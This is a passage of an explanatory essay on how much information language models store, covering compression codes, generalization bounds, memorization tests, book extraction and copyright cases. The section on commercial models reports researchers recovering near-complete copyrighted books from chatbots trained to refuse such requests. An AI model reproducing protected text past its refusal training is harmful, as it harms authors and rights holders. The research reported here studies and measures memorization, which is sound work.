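The cost of a step depends on how much the two networks disagree. Suppose each gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of one half as the next word. The sender can accept the first candidate whichever word it contains, so the choice costs essentially nothing, whereas a prequential code would spend one bit on recording the word in the real text. Now suppose that the teacher is certain of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and the student gives it a probability of only 1/8. On average it takes eight candidates to get "Paris", and it takes about three bits to record which one the sender accepted. Once the student gives "Paris"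 a probability of one half, the cost is about one bit. In general it is approximately

disagreement = Σ q log₂(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability for each possible text and p is the student's. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proven limit on the average cost is slightly higher, but the difference is negligible for the batches of more than 100,000 tokens that Qiu and colleagues used.

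Each training step adds a lot to the code if the teacher is far ahead of the student, but the student learns very little if the teacher is too close to it. Qiu and colleagues therefore averaged the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removed noise that would otherwise have made the code longer. From time to time they also reset the teacher to the student's weights and trained it on real text until its loss was as low as before. This added nothing to the code because the student was not being trained in the meantime. The new teacher predicted real text as well as the old one, but its predictions were usually closer to the student's.

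The number of candidates the sender has to examine grows exponentially with the disagreement, so encoding a model this way with large batches is impractical. Measuring the length of the code is much easier. The researchers generated each batch directly from the teacher and added up the disagreements, which took about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. Requential coding is therefore mainly a measuring method for now. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither this method nor the area estimate can be computed quickly enough to adjust a network after every batch.

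### About one bit per weight

Qiu and colleagues first tested models with 100 million weights, each trained on two billion tokens of web text or images. The requential code needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per training token than the prequential code. The complete prequential code was longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each, while the requential code took less than 4 bits per weight.

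For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget, the code length was about 1 bit per weight. That is little more than a quarter of the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found such networks could store. Above the smallest model sizes, the code length per weight fell as a power of the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, had learned less than ten times as much.

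Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. For each data set, Qiu and colleagues measured how long a code each larger model needed to match the smallest model's final loss. The code became shorter as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold, so a larger file of weights can contain a simpler description of the same predictive skill. Larger networks learn more from each token, so the student needs less guidance from the teacher. Combining the predictions of up to eight models had a similar effect. Part of the saving comes from extra computing, since the receiver has to run the larger network, and the researchers think better methods could compress the smaller models further.

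The same method can compare kinds of data. After one training pass through five billion tokens of each kind, the code was short for random and repeated strings, much longer for images, and longest for text. Finzi and colleagues had earlier found more structural information in web text than in chess games, and the least in images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99 percent of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total for all three kinds of data.

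These comparisons depend on how the data are divided into tokens. Each token was a character of text or a pixel of a small grey image, and neither is a natural unit for comparing text with images. In separate estimates based on scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues found that dividing images into larger units, which let a model concentrate on content, greatly increased their structural information, though text still had the most. The order of the data also matters. The same chess games contained more structural information when the final position came before the moves, because the models then had to infer how the position could have arisen.

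The requential code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher. It may lack details that the teacher would rarely produce unprompted, including passages the teacher has memorized word for word. The code also never gets shorter during training, so it includes information the student has since forgotten. The transformers of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, forgot one set of random sequences while learning another, and a requential code would count both. The code's length is therefore an upper limit on the information in the student and an indirect estimate of the information in a model trained in the ordinary way. The rate of 1 bit per weight also may not apply to Llama 3 8B, which trained on more than 90 times as many tokens per weight as the models that rate comes from.

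### From a short description to a guarantee

A model can fit its training examples by luck, and luck becomes more likely as the number of models to choose from increases. There are at most 2^L different models with descriptions of L bits, so a short description leaves less room for luck. For independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this gives the guarantee

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

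where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The method of describing models has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 10 percent of 10,000 example messages. If the filter's description takes 100 bits and δ is 1 percent, the last term is 0.06, so the filter will misclassify at most about 16 percent of new messages from the same source. With a description of 10,000 bits, the limit rises to 69 percent. With 100,000 bits, it exceeds 100 percent and so provides no guarantee.

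Language models need a different formula, since the tokens in a text are not independent and a very unlikely token can have an enormous code length. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived one in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. It depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training tokens. They applied it to Pythia, a family of public models, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. In an example with 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the description takes 0.15 bits per training token. The formula then guarantees that the code length on new text exceeds that on the training text by at most about 2.6 bits per token. The training text takes about 2.9 bits per token, so the limit is 5.5 bits, compared with nearly 16 for random guessing. The actual difference in code length is usually very small when a model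 sees its training text only once or a few times.

If models use a fixed number of bits per weight and train on 20 tokens per weight, the description of the model takes the same number of bits per token at every size, so its contribution to the guarantee doesn't shrink as models grow. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues suspected that describing models by their weights caused this. Another estimate of the description's size, the area under the loss curve, grew only as about the square root of the number of weights in the Pythia models, but it isn't rigorous. It was also larger than the size of the rounded weights for every Pythia model, and would become smaller only at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

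The requential code removes both problems. It is a valid description, and it takes fewer bits per training token as models and their training texts grow together, so the guarantee becomes tighter. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts web text one character at a time, the allowed difference was about 0.38 bits per character. The guarantee also reflects the harm done by repeating training text. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model many times on the same 100 million tokens, its loss on those tokens kept falling, but the description grew enough to outweigh the gain, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

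The guarantee covers only the prediction of single tokens, as if each token of the training text had been drawn again with everything before it unchanged. It doesn't extend to entire new documents or to the accuracy of the text the model writes. It holds for a slightly altered version of the model, which gives every token a small minimum probability so that no single token can add too much to the loss.

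### How the structure grows with the data

These results support part of Wolfram's conclusion that language is simpler than it seems, since what a model can learn from text is small beside the text's total information. They don't show that it has a fixed size. In the scaling law described earlier, the only term that changes as a given model trains is B / D^b, where D is the number of training tokens. Adding up how far this term lies above its final value gives the area under the loss curve:

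structural information ≈ b / (1 − b) × B × D^(1−b)

Finzi and colleagues show that their estimate for a data set of D tokens approaches this value as the computing limit rises. They use the constants that DeepMind published with Chinchilla, where b is 0.285. Doubling the data then multiplies the structural information by

2^(1 − 0.285) = 2^0.715 ≈ 1.64

The table applies the formula to three amounts of text, with the results converted from natural logarithms to bits and then to bytes.

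| Text | Structural information | Random remainder | Structure as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3.3% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 18 GB | 656 GB | 2.7% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 78 GB | 4,770 GB | 1.6% |

The second trillion tokens add about 7 GB of structure, compared with 11 GB for the first. A model learns less from each new document than from earlier ones, but the total keeps rising. Other estimates give somewhat slower growth. The 2025 bound used a later fit to DeepMind's experiments, with b at 0.37, which implies that the total grows by a factor of 1.55 each time the number of tokens doubles. The square-root growth in the Pythia measurements implies a factor of about 1.4.

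The gigabyte figures are almost certainly too high. The term for model size cancels out of the area, so the formula gives the same 78 GB for any model trained on 15 trillion tokens, including Llama 3 8B. That model's weights are only 16 GB, so at least 62 GB of the supposed structure can't be in them. The growth rate is more reliable than the figures, because it would stay the same if the area were too large by a constant factor. The requential codes also grow more slowly than the data, which fits the general pattern.

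The formula assumes that the scaling law holds for much larger amounts of text. It also applies only to programs that can run in a realistic time. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a far shorter program might predict natural data by simulating the physical laws behind them, but it would almost certainly need an infeasible amount of computation. Human text could therefore be simple in principle and still contain a great deal for any actual model to learn.

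With a thousand times as much text, the formula gives about 140 times as much structural information. This is hard to reconcile with models learning only a small, fixed core of language, because the structural information would then level off once a model had learned that core. Even the biased coin shows a little growth, because more tosses allow a more exact statement of the bias, but a thousand times as many tosses only raises the number of bits needed to state the number of heads from 10 to about 20.

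Grammar and common vocabulary could still form such a core within the larger total. A rule that applies in every sentence saves enough bits to be worth learning from a small amount of text, while facts about a minor historical figure may be worth learning only when the corpus is very large. Much of what is added as the corpus grows is probably rare words, names and facts. The estimates count bits without identifying what those bits describe, so they can't show how much of the total is grammar and how much is knowledge of particular things.

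## What models can repeat word for word

Some of the bits in a model's weights record exact wording. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse. Memorization means that the weights hold a piece of training text in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces that text. Market substitution, a legal idea, means that the reproduction is complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original. A model may have memorized a passage that no practical prompt can extract, and a few extracted paragraphs of a novel would not replace the whole book for a reader.

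Verbatim recall is output that repeats a training passage word for word. Researchers have to test for it with prompts because nobody can read passages directly off the weights.

### Three tests

In the most common test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The model takes its most probable token at every step, so each passage gives a yes or no. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 words, and a match that long is much less likely to come from guessing than a short one. Suppose a model's most probable token is right two-thirds of the time on text it has never processed. If the predictions were independent, the model would get ten tokens in a row right about 1.7 percent of the time, but fifty in a row only about once in 600 million attempts.

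A yes-or-no test misses any passage in which even one correct token was the model's second choice. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce the passage when picking tokens at random according to its own predictions. (They limited each pick to the 40 most probable tokens.)

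A 50-token passage counted as extracted if its probability under the model was at least 0.1 percent, which corresponds to a code length of at most about ten bits, or 0.2 bits per token. Ordinary text takes about 2.7 bits per token, so 50 tokens of it would take about 135 bits and have a probability of around 10⁻⁴¹. An extracted passage therefore takes less than a tenth as many bits as ordinary text of the same length.

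Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a third test. A model has memorized a passage, on their definition, if a prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. A program searches for the shortest such prompt, which can be a meaningless string of tokens, and the score is

ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt found

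If a five-token prompt elicits a 20-token quotation, the ratio of quotation to prompt is 4. The reasoning is that whatever the prompt leaves out must come from the weights. With a Pythia model of 1.4 billion weights, almost half of a set of famous quotations had ratios above 1, as did some Wikipedia sentences that recur across the web. No random string did, nor did any sentence from news articles published after the model's training. The test can also find text that a model no longer gives when asked normally. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget *Harry Potter*, but short prompts still elicited nearly as many of the original answers about the books as before.

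But a ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 2 13B. A short prompt elicited a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Another elicited a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which the model could not have memorized because he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. This probably works because a prompt token can carry more information than a token of ordinary text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an arbitrary token carries up to 15 bits, while a token of ordinary text might need only three. Five prompt tokens could therefore carry up to 75 bits, in principle enough to specify a new 20-token sentence, which would need about 60.

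### Telling stored text from predictable text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have trained on. In their extreme example, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Chatbots do this equally well with old and new text, so their success isn't evidence of memorization.

The team applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the corpus was complete. Given 50 tokens, the model correctly produced the next ten for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so prediction alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent recall. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for training passages and at most 0.04 percent for new ones.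 The rate for new passages came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

Short matches can therefore greatly inflate a result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books after further training. Cooper objects that the count included any run of five words that matched anywhere in the book. It also pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, about a hundred times as much text as the book, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that might give away the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine recall. The paper has no comparison with books the models had never processed, so we don't know how much of the 85 to 90 percent would remain under a stricter count.

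Other researchers doubt that extraction shows memorization at all, because models sometimes complete passages that weren't in their training data, as Morris and colleagues found with deduplicated text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the data often contains near-copies of such passages. They also point out that even if some passages are predictable, it doesn't follow that every extracted passage is. I find the reply convincing for long passages of distinctive prose, where the comparison text almost never passes the test.

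### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured three influences on verbatim recall by running the continuation test on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. They deliberately made repeated passages far more common in their main sample than in the Pile, so the percentages are useful for comparison but don't measure how much typical training text the models can repeat.

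Recall rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better. To check whether this explained the rise, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, and better prediction can't account for most of that difference.

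Recall also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, for passages that occurred from 2 to 900 times. Going from 5 copies to 50 raised recall about as much as going from 50 to 500. Models seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies, but sometimes did, so removing duplicates reduces verbatim recall without eliminating it.

Longer prompts also raised the completion rate. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. Failure to complete a passage from a short prompt is therefore poor evidence that the passage is missing from the weights.

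### Books in open-weight models

A model can recall a particular work completely even when its average recall over random passages is low. To measure recall of individual books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

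The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model the first half of the window and calculated the probability of the second half. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. The table shows the coverage of four books for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized more than any other model in the study.

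| Book | Coverage |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Coverage was also almost complete for George Orwell's *1984*, but it was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books. The model's extraction rate for random passages from all of Books3 was about 0.6 percent.

Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 3.9 percent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Training on a book doesn't guarantee high coverage either. Counting only passages with a probability of at least 1 percent, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 25 percent for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4 percent for Pythia 12B, although all three had trained on Books3. Short prompts also partly explain the low figures.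 Coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5 percent with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80 percent with 800.

As a check, the team tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the researchers' threshold, a probability of one in a thousand. No other passage in the novel reached even one in a quadrillion, so the threshold is very cautious.

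The coverage test keeps supplying the book's actual text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model can write out a book. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a method that looks for the most probable continuation. The only other text they supplied was a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book. The similarity was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting.

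There is a lot of partial memory between full recall and none. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author. They set the probability threshold for memorization at 10⁻²¹, above that of any passage in the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be almost certain of producing a passage right at the threshold.

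The threshold corresponds to a code length of 70 bits for 50 tokens, or 1.4 bits per token, about half the rate for ordinary text. The weights evidently hold some of the information in such a passage, but not enough for the model to write it out. The 68.5 percent figure also depends on how well a single newer book represents the author's prose as it would appear to a model that had never trained on it.

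Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original by a comma or a spelling. Allowing up to five tokens to differ raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* recoverable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to calculate such figures with little compute. The method collects a model's most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close to the original.

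### Books in commercial models

The weights of most commercial models are secret, and companies train these models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recovered long passages of books from four of these models in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, 11 of which were under US copyright. The only text they gave the models from the books was a short opening.

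Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much each has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent may reflect refusals more than memorization.

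Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less, but even the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. None of the models got past the opening of the romance novel *The Duchess War* or of a novel published after their training.

GPT-4.1 reproduced no long passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote scenes with the book's characters and events in different words. Such output scores zero on a strict count of word-for-word matches, although it contains much of the book's content.

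### Why a few books fit in the weights

A single book takes up very little space in compressed form. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters in the Books3 version. At 0.6 bits per byte, it needs

270,870 × 0.6 bits ≈ 162,500 bits ≈ 20 KB

on top of the general knowledge of English that the model has anyway. Fiction is harder to predict than average text, and at the 0.8 bits per byte that Llama 3.1 8B needs for it, the figure would be 27 KB. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could store 31.5 GB, or about 1.5 million books of 20 KB each if it stored nothing else. But Llama 3's training text as a whole takes about 5 TB in compressed form, some 160 times that capacity. The model has room for any particular book, but only for a tiny part of everything.

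How often a text is repeated largely determines whether it is worth storing in the weights. Suppose a corpus contains 100 copies of *The Great Gatsby*. If the model has no memory of the book, encoding each copy takes 20 KB, or 2 MB in total. Storing the book in the weights adds 20 KB once and removes nearly all of the 2 MB, so each stored bit removes about a hundred bits from the corrections. Storing a text of the same size that occurs only once adds 20 KB to the weights and removes 20 KB from the corrections, so nothing is gained.

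Training has a similar effect without doing this calculation explicitly. Every copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction, while the small changes from a passage that occurs once are easily lost among those from trillions of other tokens. The measurements of Carlini and colleagues fit this explanation, and so do the book results. The seven largest models that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested all recalled the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites.

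Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. The Llama team removed near-identical documents before training, so the text of *Harry Potter* must have survived in excerpts, quotations or differing copies, unless the team used some sources several times. Meta has not published how often the model was trained on each book. Differences between models of similar size also suggest that training choices matter, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say it is not fully understood why models memorize some texts and not others.

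### A searchable copy of the full text

Unlike a model's weights, a search index keeps every word of its text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built one for 5 trillion tokens. The index stores the text and a list of every position in it, sorted by the tokens that follow each position. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so a program can find them the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. Counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

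The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. It totals 35 TB, 3.5 times as much as the text alone. Llama 3's larger vocabulary would require three bytes per token, so a similar index of its 15 trillion training tokens would take up about 120 TB, or 7,500 times as much as the weights of Llama 3 8B. A newer version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index from which the program can reconstruct the original text.

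An index can also predict text. Infini-gram finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in its corpus and counts how often each token follows it. Suppose a prompt ends with "the committee will meet again on", and the longest ending found in the corpus is "will meet again on", which occurs ten times. If "Monday" follows six of those times, Infini-gram gives it a probability of 60 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested this on new documents, with a corpus of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The method gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a version limited to phrases of five tokens. This rose to over 75 percent when the matching phrase, including the predicted token, was at least 16 tokens long. Exact lookup was good at completing long words, common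 phrases and names once they had begun, but poor at supplying the first token of a name that answered a factual question, because the same fact usually appears in the corpus in different words.

The index gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matching phrase, even if the token is an ordinary continuation. In the example, "Thursday" would get zero probability if it followed none of the ten occurrences. Arithmetic coding can't encode such a token, so this index alone can't serve as a lossless compressor for new text. Language models avoid the problem because they treat similar phrases alike.

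The two methods make different errors, so they work better together. Liu and colleagues mixed the index's probabilities with those of neural models and reduced the average code length by as much as 1.9 bits per token. Looking text up can therefore recover some of what a model's weights have lost, which is also why chatbots are allowed to search documents before they answer.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

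Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book matters under copyright law. If they do, a company that distributes the model may also be distributing the book, even if no user ever extracts it. Two European courts gave different answers to this question a week apart in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that both the outputs and the memorized lyrics inside the model were infringing copies. The lyrics existed only as numbers in the weights, but the court counted them as copies because the model could reproduce them. They would easily fit in the weights, since nine lyrics of 1,500 characters each would take up only about 2 KB at 1.2 bits per character. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same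 court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the AI music company Suno in a case over six songs, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports. The Suno ruling was not yet final either.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures, whether or not the weights retained them. The High Court rejected this argument. It found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the pictures, and held that a model that has never stored or reproduced a work is not an infringing copy of it. Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address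 all UK AI copyright questions*.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that a language model could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London court considered an image model and a claim that did not depend on stored copies. Other cases have not addressed the question about weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, but that concerns the model's output rather than its weights.

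Two American judgments from 2025 dealt mainly with training and found that it can be fair use, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the authors who sued in both cases lacked compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. One of them, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, the book with less than 0.4 percent coverage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that a model like Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* but not of most other books in its training data. On their evidence, a court would have to examine each pairing of book and model separately, which makes it hard for authors to sue as a group over memorization.

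## What approximate recall saves and what it costs

A language model recalls most of what it retains from its training text in different words, and it gets some of it wrong. Both kinds of inexactness save space. An exact record of Llama 3 8B's training text would take about 5 TB, but the model's weights can hold at most about 3.6 GB, so the savings have to shrink the record by a factor of about 1,400.

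### The blurry JPEG

The best-known account of language models as lossy compression is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in *The New Yorker*. It begins with workers at a German construction company who copied a house's floor plan on a Xerox photocopier in 2013. The plan labeled the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy labeled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single image for parts of the page that looked similar, and it reused one label for all three rooms. Because the copied labels were sharp, the error was harder to notice than if they had been blurred.

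Chiang then imagines losing the internet forever and having a private server with room for only one percent of the web. A program could store the statistical regularities of the text instead of its words, and answer questions with the gist. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like that program. Its hallucinations, or plausible false statements, are compression artifacts like the copier's labels. If a program discards 99 percent of a text, we should expect it to make up a good part of what it reconstructs. Chiang also thinks the loss makes ChatGPT look more intelligent, because a paraphrase looks like understanding, while a lossless version would answer with quotations, like a search engine.

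Parts of the essay are now out of date. Chiang wrote that a model would never return an exact sequence of words, but some models can recite whole books. He argued that GPT-3 lacked real understanding because it got only ten percent of sums with five-digit numbers right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Later models do such sums without trouble. He also wrote that the analogy would stop applying once models wrote text good enough to train new models on. Developers now use such text, including the machine-written questions and answers in Motif 3's corpus. But that test is about the general quality of the output, and a model that writes an excellent explanation can still get a birthday wrong.

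Chiang's distinction between two kinds of blurriness has held up better. He considered it acceptable for a model to restate information in different words, but not to fabricate it. He didn't know whether it was technically possible to have the rewording without the fabrication.

### Two replies

The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, agreed that JPEG and language models are both lossy compression. He describes compression as replacing a probability distribution, such as that of natural images, with a similar one that takes less space to describe. The new distribution can lose something that was likely in the original or make something likely that was not. An image format should avoid the second change, but in a language model that change is generalization, which lets the model write good sentences that were not in its training text.

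Suppose a model has learned that Haydn wrote symphonies and quartets and that Mozart wrote symphonies. If it generalizes by treating the two composers alike, it will give some probability to "Mozart wrote quartets", which is true. But if it has also learned that Haydn was born in Rohrau, the same generalization will give some probability to "Mozart was born in Rohrau", which is false.

Lance Fortnow, also a computer scientist, preferred a different analogy in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A Wikipedia article is one of many equally good articles that someone could have written on its topic. Training removes the accidental choices, much as a factory removes the water from orange juice, and the model adds randomness back when it writes. In mathematical terms, Fortnow wanted a short program that describes a whole set of possible articles, with the real one as a typical member:

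length of the program + log₂(number of articles in the set) ≈ length of the shortest exact description of the real article

This is a two-part code. The second part specifies which article someone actually wrote, and a text generator replaces that part with random choices.

Fortnow's analogy works better for wording than for facts. Picking at random among good phrasings still gives a good phrasing, but a date picked at random is nearly always wrong. For the set to contain only accurate articles, the program has to include every fact in them, which makes it longer.

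A reader of Fortnow's post commented that ChatGPT does try to recreate an original, if the original is the knowledge in the text rather than the exact words. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as an error, which also affects how much approximate recall can save.

### How much space wrong answers save

The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per item that suffice when a stated amount of error is allowed. The simplest case is a set of facts with no pattern, each with one of K equally likely answers, where every answer is either right or wrong. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the standard formula for this case to language models:

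R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

Here D is the share of wrong answers, and h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. An exact record takes log₂ K bits per fact. Correcting an approximate record takes h(D) bits per fact to mark which answers are wrong, plus log₂(K − 1) bits for each wrong answer to supply the right one. The formula subtracts the bits needed for corrections from the bits needed for an exact record, because the approximate record has to contain the rest.

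The table gives the results for facts with 1,024 possible answers.

| Wrong answers | Bits per fact | Saving compared with exact storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | none |
| 1% | 9.8 | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 times |

A model that stored half the facts exactly and guessed the rest would need 5 bits per fact, one more than the minimum. The best codes save more by encoding facts together. For example, one bit can record the majority answer to three yes-or-no questions. Giving that answer to all three gets 25 percent of them wrong on average. Storing one answer exactly and guessing the other two also takes one bit, but gets 33 percent wrong on average.

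Cutting storage a thousandfold would leave 0.01 bits per fact, and even the best code would then be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. Accepting wrong answers therefore explains only a small part of the factor of 1,400.

Models also face questions about facts that were never in their training text. Wang and colleagues combined the two sources of error in one bound. If there are N possible questions, the training text answers M of them, and the model has B bits of memory, then

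share of wrong answers ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, which comes from reading the rate-distortion function backwards. Suppose there are a million questions with 1,024 possible answers each, and the training text covers 800,000 of them. With 3.2 million bits of memory, the model has 4 bits per fact, so it gets half of the covered questions wrong. It also has to guess on the 200,000 questions the text doesn't cover. In total, it gets at least 60 percent wrong. With 8 million bits it could store every fact exactly, and only the 20 percent from missing facts would remain.

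If memory stays fixed while the training text covers more facts, each fact gets fewer bits. Recall of any particular fact can then get worse even as total errors fall. Relationships between facts help, because a model that has stored someone's date of birth can work out the person's age and zodiac sign.

To test this, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B made-up facts, each linking a random name to one of ten labels. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. Errors on these facts rose as they taught the model more of them, and with more added weights, the rise came at a larger number of facts. The researchers warn that the number of added weights is only a rough measure of memory in bits, and they present compression as one of several causes of hallucination.

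### How much space different wording saves

Two studies of lossy text compression suggest how much space a different kind of tolerance might save. In *The Lossy Horizon*, Aghanya, Li and Wang (2025) used language models that fill in blanks. Their method leaves out the tokens the model can guess most easily and stores a short correction where its first guess would be wrong. The receiver runs the same model to fill the gaps. On Wikipedia text, the method restored 98 to 99.9 percent of the characters using 1.0 to 1.3 bits per character. Without the corrections, similar accuracy took 2.3 to 2.8 bits per character.

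With the corrections, the compressed text was six to eight times smaller than the original. In Delétang and colleagues' experiment, the much larger Chinchilla model needed only about 0.66 bits per byte to restore Wikipedia text exactly. The two tests used different versions of Wikipedia, but a better predictor evidently saves more space than allowing one character in fifty to be wrong. Another method in Aghanya and colleagues' study used 0.12 to 0.45 bits per character, but restored only 65 to 79 percent of the characters.

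The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much an error matters to readers. Changing "1912" to "1921" alters only two characters but makes the date wrong, while changing "began" to "started" alters more and keeps the meaning. Aghanya and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalize factual errors too little.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed a large language model's answers for a receiver that already had a smaller model. They allowed the wording of the answers to change.

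| What the receiver gets | Compressed size as share of the original |
|---|---|
| an exact answer | 7.3% |
| the most compressible of ten answers, exactly | 6.3% |
| a short rewrite | 3.4 to 3.9% |
| ten yes-or-no replies | 0.06 to 0.37% |

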